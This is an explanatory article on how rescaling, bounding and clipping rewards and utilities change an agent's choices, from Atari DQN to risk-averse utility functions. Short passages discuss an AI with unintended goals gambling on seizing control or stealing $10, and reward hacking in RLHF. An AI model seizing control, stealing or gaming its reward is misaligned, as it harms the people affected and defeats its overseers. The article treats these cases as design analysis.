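An agent with rewards in [0, 1] avoids certain death, and subtracting 1 from every reward makes it seek death instead. But the proof that it seeks death requires every reward to be below 0. If the range is [−1, 0] and the agent can get 0 at every step, it is indifferent between getting those rewards and dying.

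The position of zero also matters when death is possible but not certain and no reward is negative. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent chooses at each step between a safe reward of 1 and a risky reward of 2, with a half chance of dying before the risky reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, and always choosing the risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. If we rescale the two rewards to [0, 1], they become 0 and 1. The safe policy is then worth 0 and the risky one 1/3, so the agent takes the risk.

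AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death. Martin and colleagues prove that, as AIXI survives, its estimate for the path it actually follows approaches 0, even if the true risk does not, because it never observes its own death. It can still believe that an action it has always avoided, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal.

They suggest that negative rewards could be a safeguard, since an agent that wants to die would destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

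Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death. They propose treating missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and consider an agent that assumes the worst possible continuation. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, this gives the same values as the death interpretation. If the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, the worst continuation is a reward of 1 forever, which makes the risky policy worth 4/3 and the safe one 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers both values by 1, so the agent's choice no longer depends on the position of zero. But Wyeth and Hutter note that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

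### Constants that change during learning

If a task never ends, adding c to every reward raises the discounted return of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the best policy stays the same. The constant can still affect how an agent learns. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) explains that the constant shifts the true values relative to the agent's initial guesses. If the guesses start at 0 and the engineer adds a large positive constant, actions the agent has tried look better than untried ones, so it keeps repeating them. A large negative constant makes untried actions look better, so the agent explores more.

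A large constant can also hide small differences between the values of states. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop of three states in which one move gives a reward of 3 and the other two give nothing. With γ = 0.99, the states have values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Subtracting the average reward of 1 per step from each reward changes these values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, so the agent no longer has to learn an offset of 100 for every state.

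In practice the agent has to estimate the average as it goes. On a problem with seven states, Naik and colleagues found that subtracting a running average made the error in the estimated values fall much faster. The final error was slightly higher, because the average kept changing.

Constants that depend on past rewards can also change abruptly. Suppose an agent's first 99 rewards lie between 0 and 10, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the next is 1,005. The running mean rises to 15 and the standard deviation to about 99.5.

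| Method | 3 before | 7 before | 3 after | 7 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running minimum and maximum | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Running mean and deviation | −1 | 1 | −0.12 | −0.08 |

At any one moment, each method applies a positive affine map. But agents usually learn from a reward when it arrives, so their estimates mix rewards scaled by different maps. Suppose an agent uses the running minimum and maximum and tries option X before the outlier. X gives 3, which the agent records as 0.3. After the outlier it tries option Y, which gives 9, and records 0.009. The agent then prefers X until it has tried X often enough to correct the old estimate. It could avoid this mistake by converting its old estimates whenever the scale changes, as the Pop-Art method does for a neural network's outputs.

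With the running mean, the outlier also makes a reward of 7 negative. If the agent can end the task, that reward now encourages it to stop instead of continuing. This effect fades as ordinary rewards accumulate. After 9,900 more, the mean is 5.1, the standard deviation is about 10, and a reward of 7 becomes 0.19. With the running maximum, which never falls, a reward of 7 stays at 0.007.

Rescaling each reward by the minimum and maximum so far can keep even unbounded rewards between 0 and 1, but their total then depends on their order. Suppose the minimum so far is 0 and the maximum is 10. If rewards of 10 and then 1,005 arrive, each becomes 1, for a total of 2. In the opposite order, they become 1 and about 0.01. Any new maximum also becomes 1, whether it is 11 or 1,005.

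### Adding up several goals

When an agent rescales several goals and adds them up, the constants it subtracts don't affect its choice, because they change every option's total by the same amount. The divisors do, because they determine how much each goal counts. If an agent scales each of two goals to [0, 1] over the available outcomes and adds the results, going from the worst to the best outcome on either goal adds 1 to the total, provided the other goal's score stays the same.

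| Outcome | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Total without C | Total with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 6 | 10 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 |
| C | 0 | 100 | not available | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Without C, the agent chooses A. When C becomes available, the agent chooses B, although A and B have not changed. C extends the range of the second goal from 10 to 100, so each unit of that goal counts for a tenth as much. If the agent had kept the old scale, C would have scored 10 and the agent would have chosen it.

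The same thing happens if the two columns are the utilities of two people. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) study the rule that scales each person's utility to [0, 1] and ranks options by the sum. Kenneth Arrow proved that no reasonable rule for combining preferences can satisfy all of a short list of conditions. One of them, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, says that people's preferences about other options must not affect the choice between those available. Dhillon and Mertens show that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies their weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. Their main change is to let the strength of people's preferences count, and they argue that we can judge this strength only by comparing the two options with others.

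*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) illustrates this with an example of five children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If we scale each child's utility over x and y alone, x wins by four to one. If we also include outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to a child's scaled utility, and y wins.

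Peitler and Schlag show that scaling over the available options preserves a form of independence from unavailable ones, but the ranking can change when the menu changes. Scaling over all possible options makes the ranking independent of the menu but dependent on preferences about options nobody can choose. In the earlier example, B would beat A even when C was unavailable.

Rescaling for each menu can also lead to cycles. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives an example in which someone is unsure which of three moral theories is right and weights each by its probability.

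| Theory | Probability | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When only two options are available, each theory gives 1 to the option it ranks higher and 0 to the other. Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by 0.7 to 0.3, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4, which forms a cycle. If the person instead scales each theory once over all three options and keeps that scale, X scores 0.45, Y 0.5 and Z 0.55, and there is no cycle.

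A fixed scale still depends on which outcomes count as possible. In the example with two goals, replace C with a disaster D that has values of 0 and −90. Nobody would choose D, because it is no better than nothing for the first goal and worse than nothing for the second. But including D extends the second goal's range to 100, so A scores 1.6 and B 1.95, and the agent switches to B. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) reports that Arrow called relative utilitarianism "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this sensitivity.

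Their alternative measures each person's range only over undominated options, meaning those where no other option makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. A and B then tie whether or not D is available. An undominated option such as C can still change the result. With C available, B scores 1 and A about 0.65.

Another approach is to divide by the standard deviation over all options, which gives every goal the same variance. The range depends only on the two most extreme options, while the standard deviation depends on all of them. Suppose one goal assigns 0 to half of 100 options and 1 to the other half, while another assigns 0 to one option, 1 to another, and values close to 0.5 to the rest. Both have a range of 1, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07. Compared with dividing by the range, dividing by the standard deviation makes the second goal's differences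 count about seven times as much relative to the first's.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equal variance gives each theory an equal say. Suppose a person becomes very slightly more confident in one theory. The chance that this changes their choice between two options is proportional to the difference between the values the theory assigns to those options. If the choice does change, the improvement according to that theory is also proportional to this difference. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the difference squared, and the average squared difference over all pairs of options is proportional to the variance. If an equal say means only an equal chance of changing the decision, the same reasoning favours equalising the average absolute difference instead.

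Equal variance doesn't make the choice between A and B independent of C. If each outcome in the first table counts equally, A beats B by 3.91 to 3.66 without C. With C included, B beats A by 2.48 to 1.66, and C totals 2.42.

The scale can also change as a person learns which options they are likely to face, so they might choose an option knowing they will later wish they had chosen another. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* therefore bases the variance on the probabilities the person had before seeing any evidence, which never change.

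If the goals belong to different people, a person can also gain by lying about their utilities. In the example with A, B and C, the second person gets 5 units of utility from B, the winner. If they claim that C is worth only 10 to them, A wins with a score of 1.6, and they get 10 units from it. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is immune to lying unless it makes one person a dictator.

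## Clamping and smooth saturation compared

Every map that fits an unbounded utility function into an interval changes some of the agent's choices. Which choices it changes depends on where the map is steep and where it is flat.

### Five bounding maps

In this table, x is the amount to be mapped, α, k and s are positive numbers, and e is about 2.72.

| Map | Value at x | Steepest | Distance to the upper limit | Very large losses |
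|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | L below L, x from L to H, H above H | equally steep from L to H | zero from H onwards | all count as L |
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−αx) | at the lowest amounts | shrinks by a factor of e every 1/α units | fall without limit |
| Hyperbolic | x/(x+k) | at the lowest amounts | roughly k/x | formula fails at −k |
| Logistic sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−(x−c)/s)) | at the midpoint c | shrinks by a factor of e every s units | approach 0 |
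| Hyperbolic tangent | tanh(x/s) | at 0 | shrinks by a factor of e² every s units | approach −1 |

All of these maps except the clamp are strictly increasing, so a larger amount always gets a higher value. The last two, the sigmoid and tanh, are the same curve on different scales. Doubling a sigmoid with midpoint 0 and width s/2 and then subtracting 1 gives tanh(x/s). This rescaling is a positive affine transformation, so the two represent the same preferences.

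The exponential and hyperbolic maps look alike near zero but have very different tails. With α = 1/10 and k = 10, 100 units have a value of 0.99995 under the exponential map and 0.91 under the hyperbolic one. An agent with the hyperbolic map will give up a sure 100 units for a 92% chance of 1,000, while an agent with the exponential map needs a chance above 99.995%.

The hyperbolic map is safe only for amounts that always stay above −k. With k = 10, a loss of 9 has a value of −9 and a loss of 9.9 has a value of −99. A loss of 20 has a value of 2, which is above the supposed upper limit, so the agent would seek it out.

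Logarithms and square roots also compress large amounts, but they have no upper limit. Cramér suggested both a clamp and a square root in a 1728 letter, translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). He admitted that the clamp was not quite right, because 100 million coins give more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times more. The square root preserves this difference, and a smooth saturating map can do so while staying bounded. With k = 10 million, for example, the hyperbolic map gives 10 million coins a value of 0.5 and 100 million a value of 0.91.

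### How the maps rank the three options

The agent described at the beginning can choose 10 units for certain (A), a 50% chance of 30 (B) or a 1% chance of 10,000 (C). The table gives the expected utility of each option under nine utility functions. Numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Utility of x units | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 15 | 100 | C |
| x, clamped at 25 | 10 | 12.5 | 0.25 | B |
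| 1 − e^(−x/10) | 0.632 | 0.475 | 0.010 | A |
| 1 − e^(−x/100) | 0.095 | 0.130 | 0.010 | B |
| 1 − e^(−x/10,000) | 0.0010 | 0.0015 | 0.0063 | C |
| x/(x+10) | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.010 | A |
| Sigmoid, midpoint 20, width 5 | 0.119 | 0.449 | 0.028 | B |
| √x | 3.16 | 2.74 | 1.00 | A |
| ln(1+x) | 2.40 | 1.72 | 0.09 | A |

The three exponential maps have the same shape and the same bound, but each leads to a different choice. The widest one is nearly straight over the first few thousand units, so an agent using it chooses as a linear agent would. The square root and the logarithm lead to the cautious choice even though they are unbounded. For moderate stakes like these, a bound is a poor predictor of how cautious an agent is.

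Changing the shape while keeping the scale similar makes less difference here. The next table shows where the agent's choice changes as the scale grows.

| Map | Chooses A up to | Then B up to | Then C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp at H | H = 20 | H = 1,500 | above that |
| 1 − e^(−x/s) | s ≈ 21 | s ≈ 1,490 | above that |
| tanh(x/s) | s ≈ 21 | s ≈ 1,500 | above that |
| x/(x+k) | k = 30 | k ≈ 1,730 | above that |

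The switch from B to C comes at similar scales because, when s is around 1,500, B's prize lies on the nearly straight part of the curve and C's prize is worth almost the full 1. B's average of 15 units is therefore worth about 15/s, and a 1% chance of C's prize is worth about 0.01. These values are equal when s is 1,500. The hyperbolic map needs a somewhat larger scale because it assigns 10,000 units a value of only about 0.85 at that scale.

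Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to approximate the utility function 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the system's wealth in dollars. A system with goals its developers did not intend might then prefer a modest payment to a gamble on seizing control. The size of the payment needed depends on α, which sets the scale of the function. If α is 0.01, the system prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of unlimited wealth. If α is 0.000001, the payment has to be about $3.94 million. The second system is almost neutral towards small risks, and is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,001.

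### Measuring risk aversion by curvature

A utility function that gets flatter as the amount rises is concave, and an agent with such a function is risk-averse. A function that gets steeper is convex, and makes the agent seek risk. The curvature itself, the second derivative u″, is a poor measure of how risk-averse the agent is, because multiplying the utility function by 10 multiplies u″ by 10 without changing any choice. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, and Kenneth Arrow a year later proposed a measure that avoids this problem by dividing by the slope u′:

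ρ(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x)

HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* derives it from the risk premium, the amount an agent would give up on average to avoid a gamble. Suppose an agent has w units and faces a gamble that adds or subtracts a random amount ε, with mean 0 and variance σ². The premium π satisfies

u(w − π) = average of u(w + ε)

If the gamble is small, the left side is approximately u(w) − π·u′(w), and the right side is approximately u(w) + ½σ²·u″(w). Solving for π gives

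π ≈ ½σ²·ρ(w)

For example, 1 − e^(−x/10) has ρ = 0.1 everywhere. A coin toss that wins or loses 2 units has a variance of 4, so the agent would give up about 0.2 units to avoid it. The approximation fails for large gambles. If the agent has nothing and gets a half chance of 100 units, the formula gives a premium of 125, more than the whole prize. The agent values this gamble, which has a mean of 50 units, the same as a certain 6.9 units, so the actual premium is 43.1.

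| Utility of x units | ρ(x) | At 0 | At 10 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 1/(2x) | infinite | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| ln(1+x) | 1/(1+x) | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| x/(x+10) | 2/(x+10) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
| 1 − e^(−x/10) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sigmoid, midpoint 20, width 5 | changes sign at 20 | −0.19 | −0.15 | 0.2 |

Pratt also proved that if ρ is at least as high for one utility function as for another at every amount, an agent with the first function has at least as high a premium for every gamble, whatever its size. This holds exactly when the first function is a concave map of the second. So squeezing any utility function with a concave map, such as 1 − e^(−u), makes the agent at least as risk-averse towards every gamble as before. The theorem doesn't rank the exponential and hyperbolic maps in the table, because the hyperbolic one has the higher ρ below 10 units and the lower ρ above.

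The measure does not work for a clamp, whose ρ is 0 below its limit and undefined at the limit. An agent with a clamp at 25 is risk-neutral for gambles that stay below 25, but it prefers a sure 20 units to a 50% chance of 50 units, which it values at only 12.5.

Multiplying ρ by the amount x gives relative risk aversion, which measures an agent's aversion to gambling a given share of what it has. It is always 1 for the utility function ln x and 1/2 for √x. For x/(x+k) it rises from 0 towards 2, and for 1 − e^(−αx) it rises without limit. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, link such a rise to bounds on utility. If relative risk aversion never exceeded 1, the slope would fall no faster than 1/x, and utility would grow without limit, at least as fast as a logarithm. If it were 1 or more all the way down to zero, utility would fall without limit as x approached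 zero. A utility function bounded at both ends must therefore have relative risk aversion below 1 for some small amounts and above 1 for some large ones.

Someone who considers only realistic amounts may not need a bound. *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* grants that every unbounded utility function leads to paradoxical choices, but notes that these may involve meaningless levels of wealth. Among functions with constant relative risk aversion, it finds that only those with coefficients between 0.75 and 1.15 avoid choices that hardly anyone would make with realistic wealth. The logarithm passes this test, unlike the square root. An agent with a universal prior can't use this defence of unbounded utility, because the prior gives some weight to amounts of any size.

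### S-shaped maps and losses

The sigmoid's negative values of ρ mean that the agent seeks risk below the midpoint. With midpoint 20 and width 5, a sure 10 units have a utility of 0.119. A half chance of 20 units has the same average, but its expected utility is

½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.018 = 0.259

The agent takes the gamble, and would take it even if the sure amount were 14 units. Above the midpoint the agent is cautious, and prefers a sure 30 units (utility 0.881) to a coin toss between 20 and 40 units (expected utility 0.741).

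This behaviour makes sense for someone who has to reach a target. *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) shows that a utility function scaled to run from 0 to 1 can be read as the probability that an outcome meets an uncertain target, provided the target is independent of the gamble. It builds on *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi), which interprets expected utility as the chance that one lottery beats another. In the example, the target is probably near 20. Ten units for certain meet it only 12% of the time, while the half chance of 20 meets it 26%.

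The slope of the utility function shows how likely each target is. A sigmoid means the target is most likely near the midpoint. If low targets are the most likely, the function is concave and the agent is risk-averse throughout, as with the exponential map. A clamp between 0 and 25 means the target is equally likely to be anywhere in that range.

A designer can avoid the convex part of a sigmoid by putting the midpoint at or below the smallest possible amount, but only if losses are limited. If a function is concave everywhere and rises somewhere, its slope is at least as steep at all lower amounts. As losses grow, the function therefore falls at least as fast as a straight line and has no lower bound. So any utility function that rises somewhere and is bounded below over unlimited losses must make the agent seek risk somewhere.

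Suppose an agent must choose between a sure loss of 20 units and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. If it clamps amounts to between −30 and 30, the sure loss counts as −20 and the gamble as −15, so it takes the gamble. With tanh(x/30), the values are −0.58 and −0.5, so it again takes the gamble. An agent with the utility function 1 − e^(−x/100) would accept a sure loss of 930 units to avoid the gamble.

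That much caution is a problem when losses are unlimited, because the exponential map is bounded only above. If an agent loses n units with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, its average loss is 2 units, but its expected utility under 1 − e^(−x) is minus infinity, because eⁿ grows faster than 2ⁿ. If the agent can lose only a limited amount, such as the money in its account, the exponential map is bounded on both sides and the agent is risk-averse throughout.

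### Flat regions

An agent with a clamp at 25 is exactly indifferent between 30 units and 10,000. Its choice then depends on something else, such as a tie-breaking rule that picks the first option on a list, or a small difference in effort. If the agent subtracts a penalty for effort from the clamped value, and the penalty is 1 for 30 units and 1.01 for 10,000, it takes the 30 units.

If the agent instead subtracts costs before clamping, it ignores any cost that leaves it with at least 25 units. An agent with 10,000 units would be indifferent between keeping them all and throwing away 9,975.

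A smooth map avoids exact indifference in theory, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so the stored utility eventually rounds to exactly 1. The table shows roughly how many units that takes. Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format commonly used to train neural networks.

| Number format | 1 − e^(−x/10) | x/(x+10) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 374 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 32-bit | 173 | 336 million |
| bfloat16 | 62 | 5,100 |

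Beyond these amounts, the agent is as indifferent as a clamped agent. For the exponential map, a programmer can leave out the 1 and store −e^(−x/10) without changing the agent's preferences. Computers store numbers close to 0 much more precisely than numbers close to 1, so with 64 bits the agent can rank sure amounts up to about 7,000 units. It still can't tell many gambles apart. A half chance of 500 units and a half chance of 600 both come out as −0.5, because the chance of getting nothing contributes −0.5 and the other term is too small to change the stored sum.

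Noise can hide much larger differences than rounding does. Under 1 − e^(−x/10), the utilities of 100 and 1,000 units differ by only 0.000045. If each of an agent's utility estimates has a random error of 0.01, the agent needs to average about 48,500 of them to reduce the error to the size of this difference. Under x/(x+10), the difference is 0.08, so a single estimate is usually enough.

### What a designer has to specify

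A designer who picks a type of map, such as a sigmoid, also has to choose its centre, scale, upper and lower limits, and the quantity to be mapped, because these also affect the agent's choices.

The centre of an S-shaped map determines which reward differences affect the agent most. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested several such maps for training a language model on scores that a second model gives to its answers. Subtracting the score of a reference answer before applying the map consistently gave better results, as judged by a third model. Training starts from a model similar to the one that writes the reference answers, so the subtraction puts the early scores near 0, where these maps are steep. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid with its midpoint at 3. Its slope at 0 is about 0.0004, compared with 0.25 for the standard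 sigmoid, and the model improved more slowly at first.

Economists have faced a similar choice when describing people. As HET Website recounts, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage suggested in 1948 that utility is concave at low and high incomes and convex in between, which could explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets. Harry Markowitz objected that very rich people would then never accept a fair bet, yet some visit casinos. He proposed measuring changes from a person's usual income, so that the centre of the curve shifts when that income does.

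A scale can be too small as well as too large. In another of Forethought's examples, an AI system can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates when α = 0.01, but if α is above about 0.07, $10 is worth more than half of the maximum utility, so it steals.

Nicolas Bernoulli preferred to solve the St. Petersburg game by ignoring very small probabilities. Cramér thought an upper limit was easier to choose, because he could ask himself how much wealth would satisfy him but saw no way to determine when a probability counts as zero. An artificial agent can't ask itself this before it has preferences, so its designer has to decide which differences between very large amounts the agent may neglect. The lower limit requires a separate decision, because it determines which disasters the agent treats as equally bad.

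An agent can apply the mapping to what it gains from a choice or to everything it will have afterwards. An agent that applies x/(x+10) to its gains chooses A over B and C. If it already has 100 units and applies the same map to its total, the options are worth 0.917, 0.919 and 0.910, so it chooses B. If it clamped its total at 25 instead, it would be indifferent between all three. According to *Constant Exchange Risk Properties*, only linear and exponential utility functions give the same attitude to risk whatever the agent already has.

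The designer must also have the agent map each possible amount before averaging. If the agent averaged the units first and then applied a strictly increasing map, it would always choose C, as it would with no map. When an agent receives many rewards over time, the designer must choose whether to map each reward or their total.

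## Transforming each reward, the total or the learned values

Suppose an agent can collect either ten rewards of 1 or a single reward of 100, with no discounting. Its choice depends on whether the designer clamps each reward, the total or the learned values.

| Clamp | Ten rewards of 1 | One reward of 100 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | the single reward |
| Each reward at 1 | 10 | 1 | the ten small rewards |
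| The total at 50 | 10 | 50 | the single reward |
| The total at 5 | 5 | 5 | indifferent |

Smooth maps have the same problem. If the agent applies x/(x+10) to each reward, the two options tie at 10/11 (about 0.91), but if it applies the map to the total, the single reward is worth 0.91 and the other option 0.5.

Clamping each reward also makes the agent's caution depend on how the rewards arrive. The three options from the beginning were 10 units for certain (A), a half chance of 30 (B) and a 1% chance of 10,000 (C). If the units arrive one at a time, clamping each reward at 1 changes nothing, and the agent chooses C. If they arrive all at once, the options are worth 1, 0.5 and 0.01, and it chooses A. An agent that clamps its total at 25 chooses B in both cases.

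An agent whose utility depends on the total should therefore apply the mapping to the total. This makes planning harder, because the value of a reward then depends on what the agent has already collected.

### Why the agent has to remember what it has collected

Suppose an agent clamps its total at 25, and its last choice is between a sure 5 and a half chance of 20.

| Already collected | Sure 5 | Half chance of 20 | Choice |
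|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | the gamble |
| 15 | 20 | 20 | indifferent |
| 20 | 25 | 22.5 | the sure 5 |

An agent that already has 20 units takes a sure 5 over a chance of winning 20, because only 5 of those 20 would count toward its capped total. Its situation can otherwise be the same as that of an agent with 0.

If a fair coin flip has given the agent either 0 or 20 before this choice, an agent that remembers the result can get an expected utility of 17.5. An agent that doesn't remember gets 16.25 if it always gambles and 15 if it always takes the sure 5. If it chooses at random, it gets something between those two values.

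The usual Bellman equation assigns each state a single value, whatever rewards came before. That works for a plain sum of rewards, because past rewards add the same amount to every option. It fails when the total is clamped, because the effect of a future reward then depends on the rewards already received.

### Adding the running total to the state

The standard remedy is to treat the running total as part of the state. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, do this for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Let Vₙ(s, y) be the best expected utility when the agent is in state s, has collected y and has n steps left. Then

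V₀(s, y) = U(y)

Vₙ(s, y) = the highest average of Vₙ₋₁(s′, y + r) that any action gives

where r is the next reward and s′ the next state. In the example, V₁ is 10 for an agent with 0 and 25 for an agent with 20. Averaging these over the coin toss gives 17.5.

Bäuerle and Rieder prove that the agent needs only its current state, its total and the number of steps left to do as well as it could by remembering its whole history. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows why. For any policy that uses the whole history, there is another that at each step uses only the state and the total, and leads to the same states and totals with the same probabilities. Since utility depends only on the total, both policies have the same expected utility.

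Bäuerle and Rieder trace the idea to David Kreps's work in 1977, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) describes how Bäuerle and Ott used it in 2011 to optimise an agent's average result in its worst cases.

In the equations above, the agent receives no utility until the end, so a learning agent gets little feedback along the way. A designer can instead reward each change in utility. An agent that goes from 20 units to 40 would get a reward of 5. Once the state includes the total, this is an ordinary reward, and a standard algorithm can maximise it.

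Including the total in the state gives the agent more states to handle. If rewards are non-negative whole numbers, a clamp at 25 keeps the increase small, because the agent only has to distinguish totals from 0 to 24 and "25 or more". Discounting produces many more possible totals: with γ = 0.9 and rewards of 0 or 1, there are over a million after 20 steps. Zhang, Sinha and colleagues (2026) note in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* that existing methods typically treat the total as continuous, then either divide it into a grid or approximate the values.

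### Learning the distribution of returns

*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) combines the running total with distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent estimates the probabilities of different returns instead of only their average. To evaluate an action, the agent adds its running total to each possible future return, applies the utility function and averages the results. The paper proves that this method can maximise any expected utility in an undiscounted task of limited length.

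Their version of the running total, called the stock, also handles discounting. After each step, the agent updates it as follows:

new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ

Dividing by γ puts past rewards on the same scale as the next one. To clamp the total at 25, the agent starts with a stock of −25 and uses the utility function min(x, 0), so the stock measures how far the total is from the limit. With γ = 0.9, an immediate reward of 20 changes the stock to (−25 + 20)/0.9, or about −5.6. The agent then needs a reward of about 5.6 at the next step to reach the limit, because each unit of reward at that step adds 0.9 to the total.

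This works for the clamp because multiplying the whole shortfall by a positive number doesn't change which option is best. For 1 − e^(−x/10), the same multiplication can change the best option, because the curve bends at a particular scale. The agent then also needs to know how much the current step's rewards count, so Bäuerle and Rieder add this weight to the state.

Pires and colleagues tested a neural-network agent of this kind in simple grid worlds and in the Atari game Pong. In Pong, they trained one agent to finish close to a chosen score. They could then get different scores by changing its initial stock, without retraining.

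### When the agent can forget its total

An agent with an exponential utility function doesn't need the running total if there is no discounting. Suppose it has collected y and will collect a further x. Its utility is

1 − e^(−α(y+x)) = 1 − e^(−αy) · e^(−αx)

The factor e^(−αy) is the same for every option, so it can't affect the choice. For the same reason, the attitude of an agent with exponential utility to a gamble doesn't depend on its wealth.

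With discounting, even this agent has to keep track of time. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two gambles. One pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the other pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. Each round's payoff counts a quarter as much as the one before.

If the agent applies 1 − e^(−x) to its total, it chooses the second, safer gamble in the first round, when that gamble is worth 0.67 and the riskier one 0.49. In every later round it chooses the first gamble, which has the higher average, because the stakes are a quarter as large by the second round and the agent is less cautious about small stakes.

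The same utility function leads to a different policy if the agent applies it at each step. The agent replaces the uncertain future with the sure amount it considers equally good, then discounts that amount. The stakes now look equally large in every round, so the agent always chooses the safer gamble.

### Reward clipping in Atari games

Engineers who clip rewards usually do so to stabilise learning rather than to express a preference about risk. The best-known example is DQN, an agent that DeepMind first presented in 2013 and extended to many more Atari games in 2015. Its neural network estimates the value of each action and is trained to move those estimates towards targets from the Bellman equation.

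DeepMind trained DQN with the same settings on every game, although rewards differ greatly in size between games. In Pong, every point is worth 1 or −1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Larger rewards cause larger changes to the network, so a learning rate that works for one game can be far too high or too low for another. DQN therefore clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

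Clipping rewards makes no difference in Pong. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, it makes a ghost count no more than a pellet worth 25 points, as *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out. When all positive rewards are at least 1, a clipped agent maximises the number of times it scores rather than its total score. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Bowling, where clipping makes knocking down one pin as good as knocking down all ten.

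### Pop-Art: rescaling the targets

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed a method called Pop-Art that controls the size of the numbers the network learns from without changing the rewards. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the learning targets. For each new target Y, it first updates them:

μ_new = (1 − β)·μ + β·Y

ν_new = (1 − β)·ν + β·Y²

σ_new² = ν_new − μ_new²

Here ν is the running average of the squared targets, and β sets how quickly the averages change. The network then learns from (Y − μ_new)/σ_new instead of Y.

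If the method did nothing else, each change of scale would also change the network's estimates for every other situation. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the last layer. If that layer has weights w and a constant term b, the new values are

w_new = (σ/σ_new)·w

b_new = (σ·b + μ − μ_new)/σ_new

Suppose the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, and the network's normalised output for some action is 1. The action's estimated value is then 2 × 1 + 5 = 7. If an outlier changes the mean to 15 and the standard deviation to 100, the adjustment changes the output to −0.08, so the estimated value is still 100 × (−0.08) + 15 = 7.

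The normalised targets lie between −√((1 − β)/β) and √((1 − β)/β), however large the rewards are. With β = 0.0001, this range is about −100 to 100. So the network learns from bounded targets, but the agent still pursues the original rewards.

Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested Pop-Art on a simple prediction task in which targets were usually below 1,024, but every thousandth target was 65,535. Rescaling alone allowed faster learning, but errors on ordinary targets rose after each outlier. Pop-Art avoided most of this increase and performed much better.

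They then compared a clipped version of DQN with an unclipped version that used Pop-Art on 57 Atari games. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well on 32 games and worse on the other 25. Relative to human performance, its median improvement was 0.4 percentage points, but its mean improvement was 34 points because it did far better on a few games.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. It also scored much higher in Centipede and Gopher, but considerably lower in Video Pinball and Star Gunner. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that short-sightedness was part of the cause, since both agents used γ = 0.99 and so looked only a dozen or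 so seconds ahead.

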